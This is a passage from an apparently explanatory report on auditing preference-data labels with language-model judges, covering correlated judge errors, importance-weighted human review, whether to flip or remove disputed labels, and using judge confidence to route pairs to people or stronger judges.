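A common summary of this effect is the effective number of judges:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

Here n is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. Hossain and colleagues measured a correlation of 0.21 in a panel of ten judges, made up of five small open models with two prompts each. For that panel, the formula gives about 3.5. This figure describes how much independent information the votes contain, but three or four of the judges would not necessarily do as well as all ten.

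In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) found an even larger loss with nine models from seven families. The models decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and each correct answer was the majority vote of 100 people. The nine judges were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones on this task, and about 2.0 on preference pairs from RewardBench. When all nine gave the same answer, they were right 90.9% of the time, compared with 99.99% for independent judges with the same individual accuracy.

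Choosing judges from different companies may not help much. In tests by Hossain and colleagues, the errors of leading models from different providers had an average correlation of 0.42, compared with 0.40 for three Gemini models. Adding five small open models to six leading ones doubled the effective number of judges, from 1.9 to 3.8. But more independent votes are of limited value if the extra judges are much less accurate. The 11-model panel's majority vote was right on 91.5% of pairs, while GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 reached 93.3% on their own.

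Pooling judges also can't make up for knowledge of people's tastes that they all lack. *LLMAdBench* (2026) found that, for pairs of answers containing advertising, a majority vote of eight judges predicted the human labels less well than one small model trained on human preferences.

These correlations probably overstate how often strong judges share real mistakes. Researchers count a verdict as an error when it contradicts the reference label, so one wrong label can make several correct judges seem to err together. On HaluEval, the review found that 24 of the 26 apparent errors shared by JEV and GPT-6 Astra weren't errors. Hossain and colleagues found that reversing up to 10% of the reference labels at random barely changed the correlation in their ten-judge panel, but those judges were right only about 63% of the time, so they made many real errors. For judges that match 92% of the labels,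 a few wrong labels could account for much of the overlap. The true precision in the example could therefore be well above 49%, but measuring it would require human review.

### Errors that no judge flags

An auditor who reviewed every objection would still not find the errors the judge missed. In the first example, 2,000 of the 10,000 labels are wrong, and the judge objects to 3,100 labels but misses 500 of the wrong ones. Those 500 are among the 6,900 labels it accepted.

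The adjudication studies have the same blind spot. Nahum and colleagues kept the original label wherever the ensemble agreed with it, so they counted only errors that the ensemble disputed. *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* likewise treated a label as correct when both models matched it. Reviewing only disputed labels also makes the judge look more accurate than it is, because no one checks the labels it wrongly accepted.

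Li and colleagues' 20 controls partly checked the labels that both judges accepted. The final rulings confirmed 18 of the 20, left two undecided and overturned none. But finding no errors in a sample of 20 is compatible with an error rate of up to about 14% among such labels.

An auditor can fix this by giving every label some chance of human review, with a higher chance for flagged labels, and weighting each reviewed label by the inverse of its chance of review. A reviewed label that had a 5% chance, for example, counts as 20 labels. The table applies this method to the same 10,000 labels, using expected results.

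| | Flagged (3,100) | Not flagged (6,900) |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of review | 50% | 5% |
| Labels reviewed | 1,550 | 345 |
| Errors found | 750 | 25 |
| Weight per error | 2 | 20 |
| Estimated errors | 1,500 | 500 |

The estimate is 2,000 wrong labels, which is correct. Without the weights, the auditor would see 775 errors in 1,895 reviews and might conclude that 41% of all labels were wrong. The estimate for unflagged labels is based on only 25 errors, so it has a margin of error of about 190 labels either way. Reviewing more unflagged labels would narrow that margin.

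Gao, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing*, developed a more efficient version. Their method works in three steps:

1. Language-model judges assess every item, and people label a small first batch chosen at random.
2. The method uses those results to estimate how uncertain the human label is for each new item. It sends more uncertain items to people more often, but never lets an item's chance of review fall below a fixed minimum.
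3. It weights the human labels by their chance of review, uses the judges' verdicts on all the items to reduce random error, and updates the estimate and its margin of error.

The method's margin of error remains valid however often the auditor checks it, so the auditor can stop as soon as the estimate is precise enough. An ordinary margin of error can make the result look more certain than it is if the auditor checks repeatedly and stops at a convenient moment. On data from Chatbot Arena, the method needed about 870 human labels for an interval 10 percentage points wide, compared with about 1,100 for the best alternative.

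Gao and colleagues estimate the average of a human label, such as how often people prefer one model. An auditor could use the same method to estimate the error rate by treating "a reviewer would reverse this label" as the human label. The estimate can be valid even if the judges are biased or not independent, but only if the reviewers are right. The method estimates only how many errors remain, so finding the individual mislabeled items would take further review.

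Duolingo already uses a simpler version. *WhoSaidIt* (Gao, Monroe and colleagues, 2026) describes re-labelling short sentences for what they imply about the speaker, such as whether the speaker is a vegetarian. The team picked about twice as many sentences where a language model disagreed with the original label as sentences where it agreed. Annotators made their own decisions before anyone considered the model's output, and a senior expert checked a random sample of their work along with selected disputes. If a case remained unclear, the team kept the annotator's label.

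## What happens to a trained model when disputed labels are flipped, removed or kept?

Some wrong labels harm a trained model much more than others, so the number of errors left after an audit is only a rough guide to how the audit affects the model. To measure that effect directly, researchers clean the same dataset in several ways, train a copy of one model on each version, and compare the copies' answers.

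### Thirteen ways to clean the same data

*Clean First, Align Later* (Yeh and Li, 2025) compared 13 cleaning methods in a benchmark called PrefCleanBench. Two methods use GPT-4o as the judge, six use reward models, and five use rules of thumb, such as keeping only the most complex prompts. Most methods come in two versions, one that removes the doubtful pairs and one that flips their labels.

The datasets were HH-RLHF, HelpSteer2, PKU-SafeRLHF (answers to harmful prompts) and UltraFeedback. Only the first two have purely human labels. People and AI labelled PKU-SafeRLHF together, and GPT-4 labelled UltraFeedback.

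Yeh and Li trained Llama3-8B, a small open model, on each version of each dataset. They first trained it to imitate the chosen answers, then used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which adjusts the language model directly, without a reward model, to make the chosen answer more probable relative to the rejected one. If a label is wrongly flipped, the model therefore learns first to imitate the worse answer and then to prefer it.

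The table shows the average score that a separate reward model gave the trained models' answers. Scores are comparable only within a column. A judge (GPT-4o or any member of a committee of six public reward models) counted as disagreeing with a label if it scored the rejected answer higher than the chosen one.

| Treatment | HH-RLHF | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
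| Keep every label | 6.00 | 4.11 | 6.32 | 6.51 |
| GPT-4o objects: remove | 6.11 | 4.19 | 6.93 | 5.66 |
| GPT-4o objects: flip | 5.77 | 3.99 | 5.75 | 5.30 |
| Most of the committee objects: remove | 7.29 | 4.25 | 8.48 | 6.83 |
| Most of the committee objects: flip | 7.01 | 4.03 | 3.18 | 5.46 |
| Whole committee objects: remove | 6.28 | 4.05 | 3.27 | 5.21 |
| Whole committee objects: flip | 6.84 | 4.02 | 3.20 | 5.37 |

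With GPT-4o as the judge, flipping the disputed labels did worse on all four datasets than either removing those pairs or leaving the labels alone. Both results held on every dataset when Yeh and Li repeated the scoring with two other reward models. On HelpSteer2, even removal did worse than leaving the labels alone.

Five methods for finding doubtful pairs have both a removal and a flipping version, which gives 20 comparisons across the four datasets. Removal beat flipping in 16 of them. Removal also beat no cleaning in 13 of the 20, while flipping beat no cleaning in only 3.

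Removing the pairs that most of the committee disputed gave the highest average score of all 13 methods on every dataset. Across eight training algorithms, removal beat no cleaning in 30 of 32 cases. Across five base models, it did so in 15 of 20, and three of the five failures were on HelpSteer2. Yeh and Li did not vary the algorithm or base model for the flipping methods, so the evidence against flipping comes from one model and one algorithm.

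Some of the gaps are hard to explain by label errors. On PKU-SafeRLHF, removing the pairs that the whole committee disputed roughly halved the score, but removing a larger set that includes all of those pairs raised it by a third. On HelpSteer2, the smallest dataset, removing the 10% of pairs that another method rated most doubtful lowered the score to 5.66, while removing 20% raised it to 6.53. Yeh and Li give one result per setting, without a margin of error, and chance differences between training runs may account for part of these swings. The apparent harm from removing the pairs GPT-4o disputed on HelpSteer2 is about the same size, so it could also be chance.

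### Why removal tends to beat flipping

Flipping a label helps only if the rejected answer is better. Yeh and Li read 50 HelpSteer2 pairs that most of the committee disputed and 50 that it accepted. Many of the disputed pairs had poor prompts, such as a bare greeting, a vague question, or a request for product descriptions without any product data. Their answers were often generic or invented. Flipping the label on such a pair trains the model to prefer a different bad answer, whereas removing the pair gets rid of both. Some of the disputed labels were correct, and flipping them introduced errors.

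Yeh and Li offer a similar explanation for why the committee did better than GPT-4o. They argue that when both answers are harmful, a single judge has to pick one and so keeps the pair about half the time, while a committee tends to split, which makes the pair more likely to be removed. This doesn't follow from their voting rule, which removes a pair only if more than half of the six models object. If each model chose at random, at least four would object only 34% of the time, so the committee would keep more of these pairs than GPT-4o would. The committee probably did better for another reason, such as more accurate verdicts.

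Removal may also help for reasons that have little to do with wrong labels. One of the rules of thumb keeps the 6,000 most complex prompts without using the labels. On HH-RLHF, this removes more than 96% of the data, yet the resulting model scored 6.72, well above the 6.11 from removing the pairs GPT-4o disputed. The rule also did better than GPT-4o's removals on PKU-SafeRLHF and HelpSteer2. A company whose model improves after it removes disputed pairs therefore can't conclude that the labels were wrong. PrefCleanBench doesn't test removing pairs at random, which would have helped separate the effect of removing wrong labels from the other effects of removal.

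### Models measuring models

Nobody knows which labels in the four datasets are wrong, so Yeh and Li could not calculate flag precision or count missed errors. They had to use other models to judge each cleaning method by the model trained on its data.

The reward model that produced the scores in the table may share preferences with the committee. Liu and colleagues found that 16 of the top 20 models on RewardBench had the same base model or very similar training data. They list this reward model as related to their own earlier series, and one model from that series was on the committee. This overlap could inflate the committee's results. But it can't easily explain why removing labels worked better than flipping them, because a reward model that shared the committee's preferences should have favored the flipped labels at least as much.

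Yeh and Li also had GPT-4o compare each new model's answers to 200 prompts with those of the model trained on uncleaned data. Flipping the labels GPT-4o disputed produced a higher rate of wins and ties than removing the pairs, both on HH-RLHF (57.0% to 49.0%) and on HelpSteer2 (51.5% to 47.0%). This is the reverse of the reward model's ranking. Each percentage has a margin of error of about 7 points, and because ties count as successes, two equally good models would both score above 50%.

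GPT-4o's role in both stages is a more serious problem. A model trained on GPT-4o's verdicts has learned GPT-4o's preferences, and GPT-4o then judges whether the model has improved. In a check on 50 prompts, people largely agreed with GPT-4o, but the check covered a model trained on the committee's removals, where this problem doesn't arise.

The GPT-4o version dates from May 2024. Newer judges make fewer mistakes on questions with checkable answers, so flipping labels on those questions might do less damage. A better judge would not help with pairs in which both answers are bad.

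### Two cases where flipping helped

*RLTHF* reports the opposite result for labels disputed by a reward model. The researchers trained a reward model on the original human labels, flipped the labels it contradicted, and used DPO to train a small language model on each version of the labels. They also trained one on GPT-4o's verdicts. Claude 3.5 Sonnet compared the trained models with the starting model on 4,000 test prompts from HH-RLHF and 4,000 from TL;DR, a set of Reddit posts with summaries.

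| Labels used in training | Win rate, HH-RLHF | Win rate, TL;DR |
|---|---|---|
| Original human labels | 51.0% | 59.4% |
| GPT-4o's verdict on every pair | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| Human labels, with the reward model's objections flipped | 55.7% | 60.2% |

A company that flips every label its judge disputes ends up with the judge's verdict on every pair. The GPT-4o figures therefore show that doing this with GPT-4o would bring no gain on either dataset, and perhaps a small loss on HH-RLHF. Flipping the labels that the reward model disputed gave a clear gain on HH-RLHF, but the gain on TL;DR was within the margin of error, about 1.5 points for each figure.

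One of the methods in PrefCleanBench also flips the labels that reward models trained on the same data rate as least plausible, and it lowered the HH-RLHF score from 6.00 to 5.25. Differences in training may explain part of the conflict, since Yeh and Li repeated the imitation step on the flipped labels, while the versions in *RLTHF* all started from the same model. *RLTHF* didn't test removal, so it can't show whether removing the same pairs would have worked even better.

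Liu and colleagues also benefited from flipping labels. When they reversed the labels on pairs from their discard pool of 14 million and added those pairs back, their best reward model's average across seven benchmarks rose from 85.8 to 88.6. In an early version of the project, adding reversed pairs helped at every stage. But most of the labels in this collection came from language models rather than people, so the result provides little evidence about overriding human raters. A check of their filter found 92% agreement on the flipped pairs, far higher than the flag precision in most of the human adjudication studies, but Liu and colleagues caution that they lacked the resources to verify the flipped pool thoroughly.

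### Wrong labels on close pairs

Wu tested the effect of wrong labels by randomly swapping between 0% and 50% of the training labels in HH-RLHF. He trained two reward models on this data, one with 86 million parameters (DeBERTa) and one with 2 billion (Gemma), and tested them on 8,552 pairs whose labels he had not changed.

Swapping a moderate share of the labels reduced accuracy only slightly. For DeBERTa, it fell by 0.9 percentage points with 10% of the labels swapped, 2.5 points with 20%, and 4.5 points with 30%. The average gap between the scores of the preferred and rejected answers shrank much faster, halving when Wu had swapped about 16% of the labels for DeBERTa and 33% for Gemma.

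The Bradley–Terry rule explains why the two measures diverge. Suppose raters prefer answer A to answer B 75% of the time, which corresponds to a score gap of 1.10. If 20% of labels flip at random, the share of labels favoring A falls to 65% and the score gap to 0.62. The gap shrinks by 44%, but A still scores higher, so accuracy doesn't change.

Accuracy also doesn't show changes that cancel out. With 10% of labels swapped, DeBERTa chose a different answer on 11.3% of the test pairs than it did when trained without swapped labels. Accuracy fell by only 0.9 points, so about 6.1% of pairs must have gone from right to wrong and about 5.2% from wrong to right.

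Wu then swapped the labels on 30% of the pairs, choosing either those with the clearest preference or the closest ones. Swapping the closest pairs nearly eliminated the score gap in both reward models, while swapping the clearest left it largely intact. The table shows how often DeBERTa's choice differed from that of the model trained without swapped labels.

| Labels swapped | Test pairs with a changed choice |
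|---|---|
| 10%, at random | 11% |
| 30%, at random | 20% |
| 30%, the clearest pairs | 23% |
| 30%, the closest pairs | 40% |
| 50%, at random | 44% |

This result is surprising because reversing a preference that 90% of people share should mislead a reward model more than reversing one that 55% share. Wu suggests that close pairs contribute a disproportionate share of what a reward model learns, but he doesn't define the margin he used to rank the pairs, which makes the finding hard to interpret. Both reward models are also much smaller than the ones companies use, and the larger of the two withstood random swaps better. Other researchers would need to repeat the targeted test before anyone relied on the result.

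If the finding holds, it is a reason not to override labels automatically, because judges make most of their mistakes on close pairs. Suppose 3,000 of 10,000 pairs are close, and the raters are right on 75% of these and the judge on 60%. On the other 7,000, the raters are right 95% of the time and the judge 97%.

| Labels overridden | Wrong labels, close pairs | Wrong labels, clear pairs | Total |
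|---|---|---|---|
| None | 750 | 350 | 1,100 |
| All disputed labels | 1,200 | 210 | 1,410 |
| Disputed labels on clear pairs only | 750 | 210 | 960 |

Flipping every label the judge disputes removes a net 140 errors among pairs where Wu found that errors do little harm, but adds 450 among pairs where he found that they do the most. Wu's test was harsher, because he flipped the labels on all of the closest pairs, while a judge would flip only the ones it disputed.

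Independently of Wu's targeted test, a judge's wrong overrides also differ from random swaps because a biased judge makes the same mistake on similar pairs. Random swaps shrink a score gap but reverse it only if they affect more than half of the labels. A judge that favours length could reverse the gap on close pairs where the raters preferred the shorter answer.

A company might not notice if its reward model learned the judge's biases from the changed labels. The model's accuracy on held-out human labels may fall by only a point or two. If the judge has also changed those held-out labels, accuracy could even rise, because it would then measure agreement with the judge.

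Swapped labels do worsen the answers that a reward model selects. Wu had another language model write 64 answers to each of 200 prompts, had each reward model pick the answer it scored highest, and scored the picks with the undamaged reward model. The benefit of picking shrank as the share of swapped labels grew, and at 50% the picks were no better than random. Even then, the damaged model's own scores for its picks kept rising as it had more answers to choose from, so a company watching only those scores would have seen steady improvement.

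### Sending selected pairs to people

Instead of auditing human labels afterwards, a company can let the judge label first, as in *AURA*. *RLTHF* routes pairs between AI and people in this way:

1. GPT-4o labels every pair, and the team trains a reward model on its verdicts.
2. The team ranks the pairs by how far the answer GPT-4o chose outscores the other one. GPT-4o is usually right about the pairs at the top of the ranking.
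3. At the very bottom, where the reward model strongly prefers the other answer, the team flips the label without review. People label the pairs next to these.
4. The team trains a new reward model on the human labels, each counted four times, and on GPT-4o's safest verdicts. It leaves out many of the doubtful pairs, then repeats the process.

After several rounds of retraining on a quarter of the data, the final reward model labels the whole dataset. With human labels for 6% of HH-RLHF, accuracy rose from GPT-4o's 74.7% to 89.6%, and with human labels for 7% of TL;DR, it rose from 78.8% to 88.0%. Using the same number of human labels on random pairs produced about a sixteenth of the improvement on HH-RLHF and a fifth on TL;DR. Without human labels, five rounds of retraining improved accuracy by less than one point.

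The team reports that this matches full human annotation. Language models trained on the resulting labels won 58.1% of comparisons on HH-RLHF and 62.3% on TL;DR, compared with 55.7% and 60.2% for the "human" labels. But the team had altered those "human" labels, which are the ones in the earlier table, by flipping the 25% (HH-RLHF) or 20% (TL;DR) that a reward model disputed. The 6% and 7% came from the same altered labels, not from new annotators. The flips made the labels easier for a reward model to predict, which helps to explain how accuracy reached 89.6% on a dataset whose original labels people often dispute. The advantage over random selection is more convincing, because both approaches were trying to reproduce the same labels. It remains unclear how few human labels would be enough with real raters.

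Liu and colleagues used human labels, and their results support the idea that a modest amount of human work matters. In a test of one round of their process, filtering new pairs with language models alone raised the reward model's average score by 0.1 points, which could be chance. Filtering them with human labels raised it by 2.3 points. Showing the language models similar pairs that people had already labelled raised the score by 0.9 points more than using the language models alone. The judges included models from 2024, and Liu and colleagues could not afford to run the newest reasoning models at scale.

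The benefit of human annotation depended heavily on the information and tools the annotators had. When they saw only the conversation and the two answers, as an ordinary rater does, their labels raised the score from 71.0 to 71.4, a gain too small to distinguish from differences between the batches of data. When they also had a description of the task and a guideline for each pair, the score reached 72.1. When they could also use search engines and language models to check facts and run code, it reached 74.2.

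## Can a judge's confidence show which objections to trust?

Sending pairs to people helps only if the company can tell which ones to select. One guide is the judge's confidence, an estimate of how likely its verdict is to be right. If that estimate is reliable, an auditor can treat confident objections differently from doubtful ones.

### Ways to obtain a number

An auditor can obtain judge confidence in four main ways:

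- Stated confidence: the prompt asks the judge for a percentage along with its verdict.
- Token probability: a language model gives every possible next token (a word or part of one) a probability, so the auditor can read off how much it gave to "A" and to "B".
- Agreement among samples: the auditor asks the same question many times and records what share of the replies give the most common verdict.
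- Simulated annotators: the auditor shows the judge a few of one person's past choices and asks it to predict that person's choice on the new pair, then does the same with other people's choices and averages the predictions.

Token probabilities are becoming harder to get. Hsiao (2026) notes in *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* that Claude models have never returned them and that Gemini stopped with version 3.1 Pro. Repeated sampling works with any model, but it costs more, and a judge that makes the same mistake every time will look certain. With open models, an auditor can also train a probe on the judge's activations. *Calibrating LLM Judges* (2025) found this approach to be better calibrated than stated confidence or repeated sampling.

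### What calibration means

A judge is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. For example, about 80% of the verdicts it gives with 80% confidence should be correct. The judge in this invented example is overconfident.

| Confidence | Verdicts | Correct | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 600 | 510 (85%) | 10 points |
| 75% | 300 | 195 (65%) | 10 points |
| 55% | 100 | 55 (55%) | 0 points |

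The expected calibration error is the average gap, weighted by the number of verdicts. Here it is 9 points.

An auditor also needs the judge's confidence to be higher for correct verdicts than for wrong ones. The judge above is right 76% of the time, so if it reported 76% confidence for every verdict, it would be perfectly calibrated, but its confidence would be useless for choosing between objections. Researchers measure how well confidence separates correct verdicts from wrong ones with the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct verdict has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

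*Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) compared three kinds of confidence on pairs of chatbot answers from AlpacaEval, using the human annotators' majority choice as the correct verdict.

| Kind of confidence | GPT-4 Turbo, calibration error | GPT-4 Turbo, AUROC | Mistral-7B, calibration error | Mistral-7B, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 21.7 points | 0.642 | 37.4 points | 0.457 |
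| Stated | 21.5 points | 0.550 | 41.4 points | 0.490 |
| Simulated annotators | 9.5 points | 0.723 | 7.5 points | 0.632 |

Simulated annotators did best. When random choices replaced the human ones in GPT-4 Turbo's examples, its calibration error was still only 11.3 points. Most of the improvement in calibration therefore came from varying the examples and averaging the results, and perhaps not from the judge imitating people.

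These models are old, and stated confidence has improved since. Hsiao found that on recent GPT models it had become a better guide than token probability to quality on subjective tasks. It also helped to warn the judge in the prompt that it had been overconfident in the past, and to tell it to argue for both verdicts before choosing. Together, these additions cut Claude Sonnet 4.5's calibration error on a set of fact-checking tasks from 8.9% to 3.8%. Hsiao's judges assessed one answer at a time, but Li and colleagues found that stated confidence can also work when judges compare two answers. GPT-6 Astra's stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.894 on RewardBench and 0.907 on JudgeBench.

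However, Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026), in *SCOPE*, found that the stated confidence of Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, had an AUROC of about 0.5 on three preference benchmarks, which is no better than chance. Its token probabilities reached 0.66 to 0.73. A company therefore has to test the particular judge and kind of confidence it plans to use.

### How "Trust or Escalate" sets a threshold

Even a judge with imperfect calibration can be useful if the auditor chooses the cut-off from data. The method of Jung and colleagues lets a user set a limit on how often the accepted verdicts may disagree with people, such as 10%. It works as follows:

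1. People label a calibration set, usually 500 pairs drawn from the same source as the pairs to be judged.
2. The judge gives a verdict and a confidence for each pair in the set.
3. Starting from a very strict threshold, such as 0.999, the method counts how many verdicts meet it and how many of those disagree with the human label. It then calculates an upper bound on the true disagreement rate, allowing for chance.
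4. If the bound is within the limit, the method tries a slightly lower threshold. It stops when the bound exceeds the limit and keeps the last threshold that passed.
5. On new pairs, the method accepts verdicts that meet the threshold. Otherwise the judge abstains.

Suppose 200 verdicts meet one threshold and 12 of them (6%) disagree with the human label. The upper bound on the disagreement rate is about 8.8%, which is under the 10% limit, so the threshold passes. At the next threshold, 250 verdicts qualify and 20 (8%) disagree. The observed rate is under the limit, but the upper bound is about 10.7%, so the search stops.

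Allowing for chance made the method much more reliable. On TL;DR summaries, Jung and colleagues repeated the procedure with 1,000 random splits of the data and a 10% limit on disagreement. Choosing GPT-4 Turbo's threshold from the observed disagreement rate alone kept disagreement within the limit in only 47.5% of runs, and accepting every verdict with at least 90% confidence did so in 42%. The full method, which allows for chance, did so in 90.8%, close to the 90% it was designed for.

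To save money, the researchers arranged three judges in a cascade. Mistral-7B judged every pair, GPT-3.5 Turbo judged those on which Mistral-7B abstained, and GPT-4 Turbo judged the rest. Each judge had its own threshold, calibrated on the pairs on which the cheaper judges had abstained. The cascade accepted verdicts on 55.7% of the TL;DR pairs, and more than half of those verdicts came from the two cheaper judges. On Chatbot Arena, with a limit of 15%, it accepted verdicts on 63.2% of the pairs.

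The judges tended to abstain on pairs that people also found debatable. Jung and colleagues collected three to five new human choices for each of 600 Chatbot Arena pairs. On average, 90.2% of people sided with the majority on pairs the judges accepted, compared with 81.5% on pairs where the judges abstained.

### What the guarantee covers

The guarantee is that, with 90% probability over the choice of calibration set, the accepted verdicts on similar new pairs will disagree with the human majority no more often than the chosen limit. It depends on two conditions that matter for an audit.

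The new pairs must resemble the calibration pairs. Jung and colleagues tested one departure from this by calibrating on some models' answers and judging answers from others. The method still met its target in over 90% of runs, though it accepted fewer verdicts. They did not test a change of language, task or rater guideline. The limit applies to the accepted verdicts as a whole, so disagreement on one type of question could be far higher.

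The other condition is that a verdict counts as "correct" if it matches the kind of label in the calibration set. If ordinary raters supplied those labels, every objection counts as the judge's mistake. A 10% limit then keeps objections to at most about 10% of the judge's confident verdicts, but it doesn't show which of them are right.

Even after a judge's confidence is calibrated against carefully adjudicated labels, most of its confident objections can be wrong. Suppose a judge is confident about 1,000 pairs and wrong on 10% of them, the most the guarantee allows, and 5% of the human labels are wrong. If the errors are independent, the judge correctly objects to 45 of the 50 wrong labels and wrongly objects to 95 of the 950 correct ones, so only 32% of its confident objections are right.

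Later methods keep the same definition of a correct verdict. Badshah and colleagues average the judge's token probabilities over both answer orders, which lowers its confidence when swapping the answers changes the verdict. This let them accept up to 2.4 times as many verdicts as simpler methods under the same limit. A verdict still counts as an error whenever it contradicts the human label. *Multi-Expert Conformal Risk Control for Pairwise LLM Judging in Open-Ended Dialogue* (2026) uses human preference labels in the same way and sends people the pairs on which the judge abstains.

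An auditor could adapt the method by calibrating it on objections alone, with people ruling blind on each one. The limit would then apply to the share of objections that are wrong. To show with 90% certainty that at most 10% of confident objections are wrong, the auditor would need at least 22 rulings if people agreed with the judge every time, or 52 if they disagreed twice. A larger sample won't help if more than 10% of the judge's confident objections are in fact wrong.

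### Leaving the uncertain items to people

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a model's confidence can be used to divide work between the model and people. The Google DeepMind researchers used 1,918 sentences from answers by Google's Gemini models that careful raters had marked as accurate or inaccurate. An AI rater searched the web for evidence and judged each sentence 50 times. Its verdict was the most common rating, and its confidence was the share of valid ratings that matched it.

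The researchers also recruited 475 people through Prolific to rate the same sentences without AI help, and each sentence received an average of 5.5 ratings. They used the AI's verdict when its confidence was above 0.62 and the human majority vote for the other 280 sentences.

| Who decided | All 1,918 sentences | The 280 low-confidence sentences |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 87.7% | 60.5% |
| Human majority alone | 80.6% | 71.3% |
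| AI, with people deciding the 280 | 89.3% | 71.3% |

The gain over the AI alone was 1.6 points, or about 30 sentences, and was statistically significant. This may slightly overstate the benefit, because the researchers chose the 0.62 threshold from those that worked best on these same sentences. A range of other thresholds also beat the AI alone.

Routing worked because the sentences that were hard for the AI were less hard for people. The published figures imply that the AI was right on about 92% of the sentences it kept and the human majority on about 82%. On the 280 low-confidence sentences, the AI's accuracy was about 32 points lower, while people's was 11 points lower.

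For an audit, this means that who is probably right in a disagreement can depend on the AI's confidence. The AI was more accurate than people on the sentences it kept, so it must have been right in most of the disagreements there, and people must have been right in most of those on the 280. However, the result concerns facts that anyone can look up and raters with no special skill in checking them. The researchers then tested whether AI assistance could improve people's accuracy on the 280.

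### Passing uncertain pairs to a stronger judge

Li and colleagues used confidence to decide when to pay for a better judge. JEV, their inexpensive judge, compared each pair in both orders, and they averaged the probabilities. If JEV's confidence was at least 0.9, they kept its verdict. Otherwise, GPT-6 Astra judged the pair without seeing JEV's verdict. They set this threshold before seeing the test results.

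| Test pairs | JEV alone | GPT-6 Astra alone | Cascade | Pairs escalated | Cost compared with GPT-6 Astra alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench (1,340) | 92.8% | 92.4% | 93.7% | 25% | 27% |
| JudgeBench (270) | 81.3% | 93.0% | 92.2% | 65% | 67% |
| All (1,610) | 90.9% | 92.5% | 93.4% | 31% | 41% |

The escalated pairs contained 85% of JEV's errors. The cascade could beat GPT-6 Astra on RewardBench because JEV was right on some pairs that the stronger model got wrong. The cascade can't correct a mistake that both judges make, and GPT-6 Astra also made 15 of JEV's 75 errors on the full JudgeBench set.

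A threshold that works for one kind of question may lower accuracy on another. With GPT-5.6 Sol as the stronger judge, the selection rule gave a threshold of 0.7, which raised accuracy by 0.8 points on RewardBench but lowered it by 4.8 on JudgeBench. Li and colleagues therefore recommend labelling about 100 pairs from each workload and allowing for chance when setting the threshold. In simulations, separate thresholds set this way lowered accuracy by more than two points less than 1% of the time. Thresholds based on observed accuracy alone did so 40% to 50% of the time.

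In a live test of this procedure on 570 new pairs, JEV alone was right only 76.1% of the time. The thresholds rose to 0.95 and 0.99, and the cascade sent 74% of the pairs to GPT-6 Astra. The cascade matched Astra's 90.2% accuracy at about three-quarters of the cost.

The same data show how a confidence filter might affect the reliability of objections. At a confidence of 0.9 or more on a single call, JEV contradicted the benchmark label on 2.1% of RewardBench pairs and 6.5% of JudgeBench pairs. GPT-6 Astra did so on 3.5% and 2.0%, respectively. The next table treats the benchmark labels as correct and assumes that 10% of the human labels in an audit are wrong at every level of judge confidence.

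| Judge and type of pair | Flag precision, all objections | Flag precision, confidence of at least 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| JEV, RewardBench | 58% | 84% |
| JEV, JudgeBench | 29% | 61% |
| GPT-6 Astra, RewardBench | 58% | 75% |
| GPT-6 Astra, JudgeBench | 60% | 84% |

This large improvement depends on a generous assumption, because raters probably make fewer mistakes on the clear pairs, which are also the ones a judge is confident about. If only 3% of the labels on JEV's confident RewardBench pairs were wrong, flag precision there would be 59%, about the same as with no filter. JEV was also this confident on only 39% of JudgeBench pairs, so an auditor who acted only on confident objections would miss any label errors in the other 61%.

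### Confident and wrong

The same confidence score can mean different things from different judges. On JudgeBench, 12% of JEV's errors had a confidence of at least 0.9, compared with 25% of GPT-6 Astra's and 68% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's. About half of Gemini 3.1 Pro's order-dependent verdicts also had confidence this high, but none of GPT-6 Astra's did. Averaging over both response orders exposes some of this false certainty. It raised the AUROC of Gemini 3.1 Pro's confidence from 0.817 to 0.905 but made little difference to JEV's.

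Averaging doesn't help much when style misleads the judge. Li and colleagues tested JEV on RM-Bench, which presents the same content in plainer and more elaborate styles. When the better answer was also the more elaborate one, 1.5% of JEV's confident verdicts were wrong, compared with 7.9% when the worse answer was more elaborate. In the latter case, the AUROC was 0.764, down from 0.839 when the styles matched. Raising the threshold to 0.99 removed nearly all the confident errors, but 76% of the pairs then had to go to the stronger judge.

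Li and colleagues asked three judges whether each of 200 general answers contained invented facts, without giving them a source to check against. The judges' confidence was no guide to which of their verdicts to trust.

| Judge | Agreement with human labels | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|
| JEV | 53.5% | 91% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 54.0% | 94% |
| GPT-5.4 | 56.0% | 96% |

Each label applied to half of the answers, so guessing would score about 50%. JEV's AUROC was 0.498, so no threshold could have separated its correct verdicts from its errors. The same judges agreed with about 69% of the labels on summaries that came with their source document. The two sets differed in other ways, and wrong labels may explain some of the disagreement, but the result is a serious concern for preference audits, where raters often compare long answers without any reference. A judge may report as much confidence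 on those comparisons as on questions it can check.

### Predicting agreement from a few human checks

*AURA* estimates how likely people are to agree with each verdict, using a small set of verdicts that people have checked rather than the judge's own confidence. The judge picks a winner in every pair. A reward model then turns the two answers into lists of numbers, and the difference between the lists represents the pair. A small network learns from the checked verdicts which kinds of pair the judge tends to get right.

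The method applies what it learns to similar unchecked pairs, sends the more uncertain or informative ones to people, and repeats the process with their answers. Finally, it reverses the verdicts that people would probably reject.

On coding questions from MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena, this raised GPT-5.4's agreement with human choices from 63.9% to 67.2%, using about 101 human checks for 2,949 pairs. Four standard classifiers trained on 590 checks all did worse than leaving GPT-5.4's verdicts unchanged. Agreement rose much more for the small model Qwen2.5-7B, from 53.7% to 77.7% with about 279 checks, though individual runs differed by up to 9.8 points.

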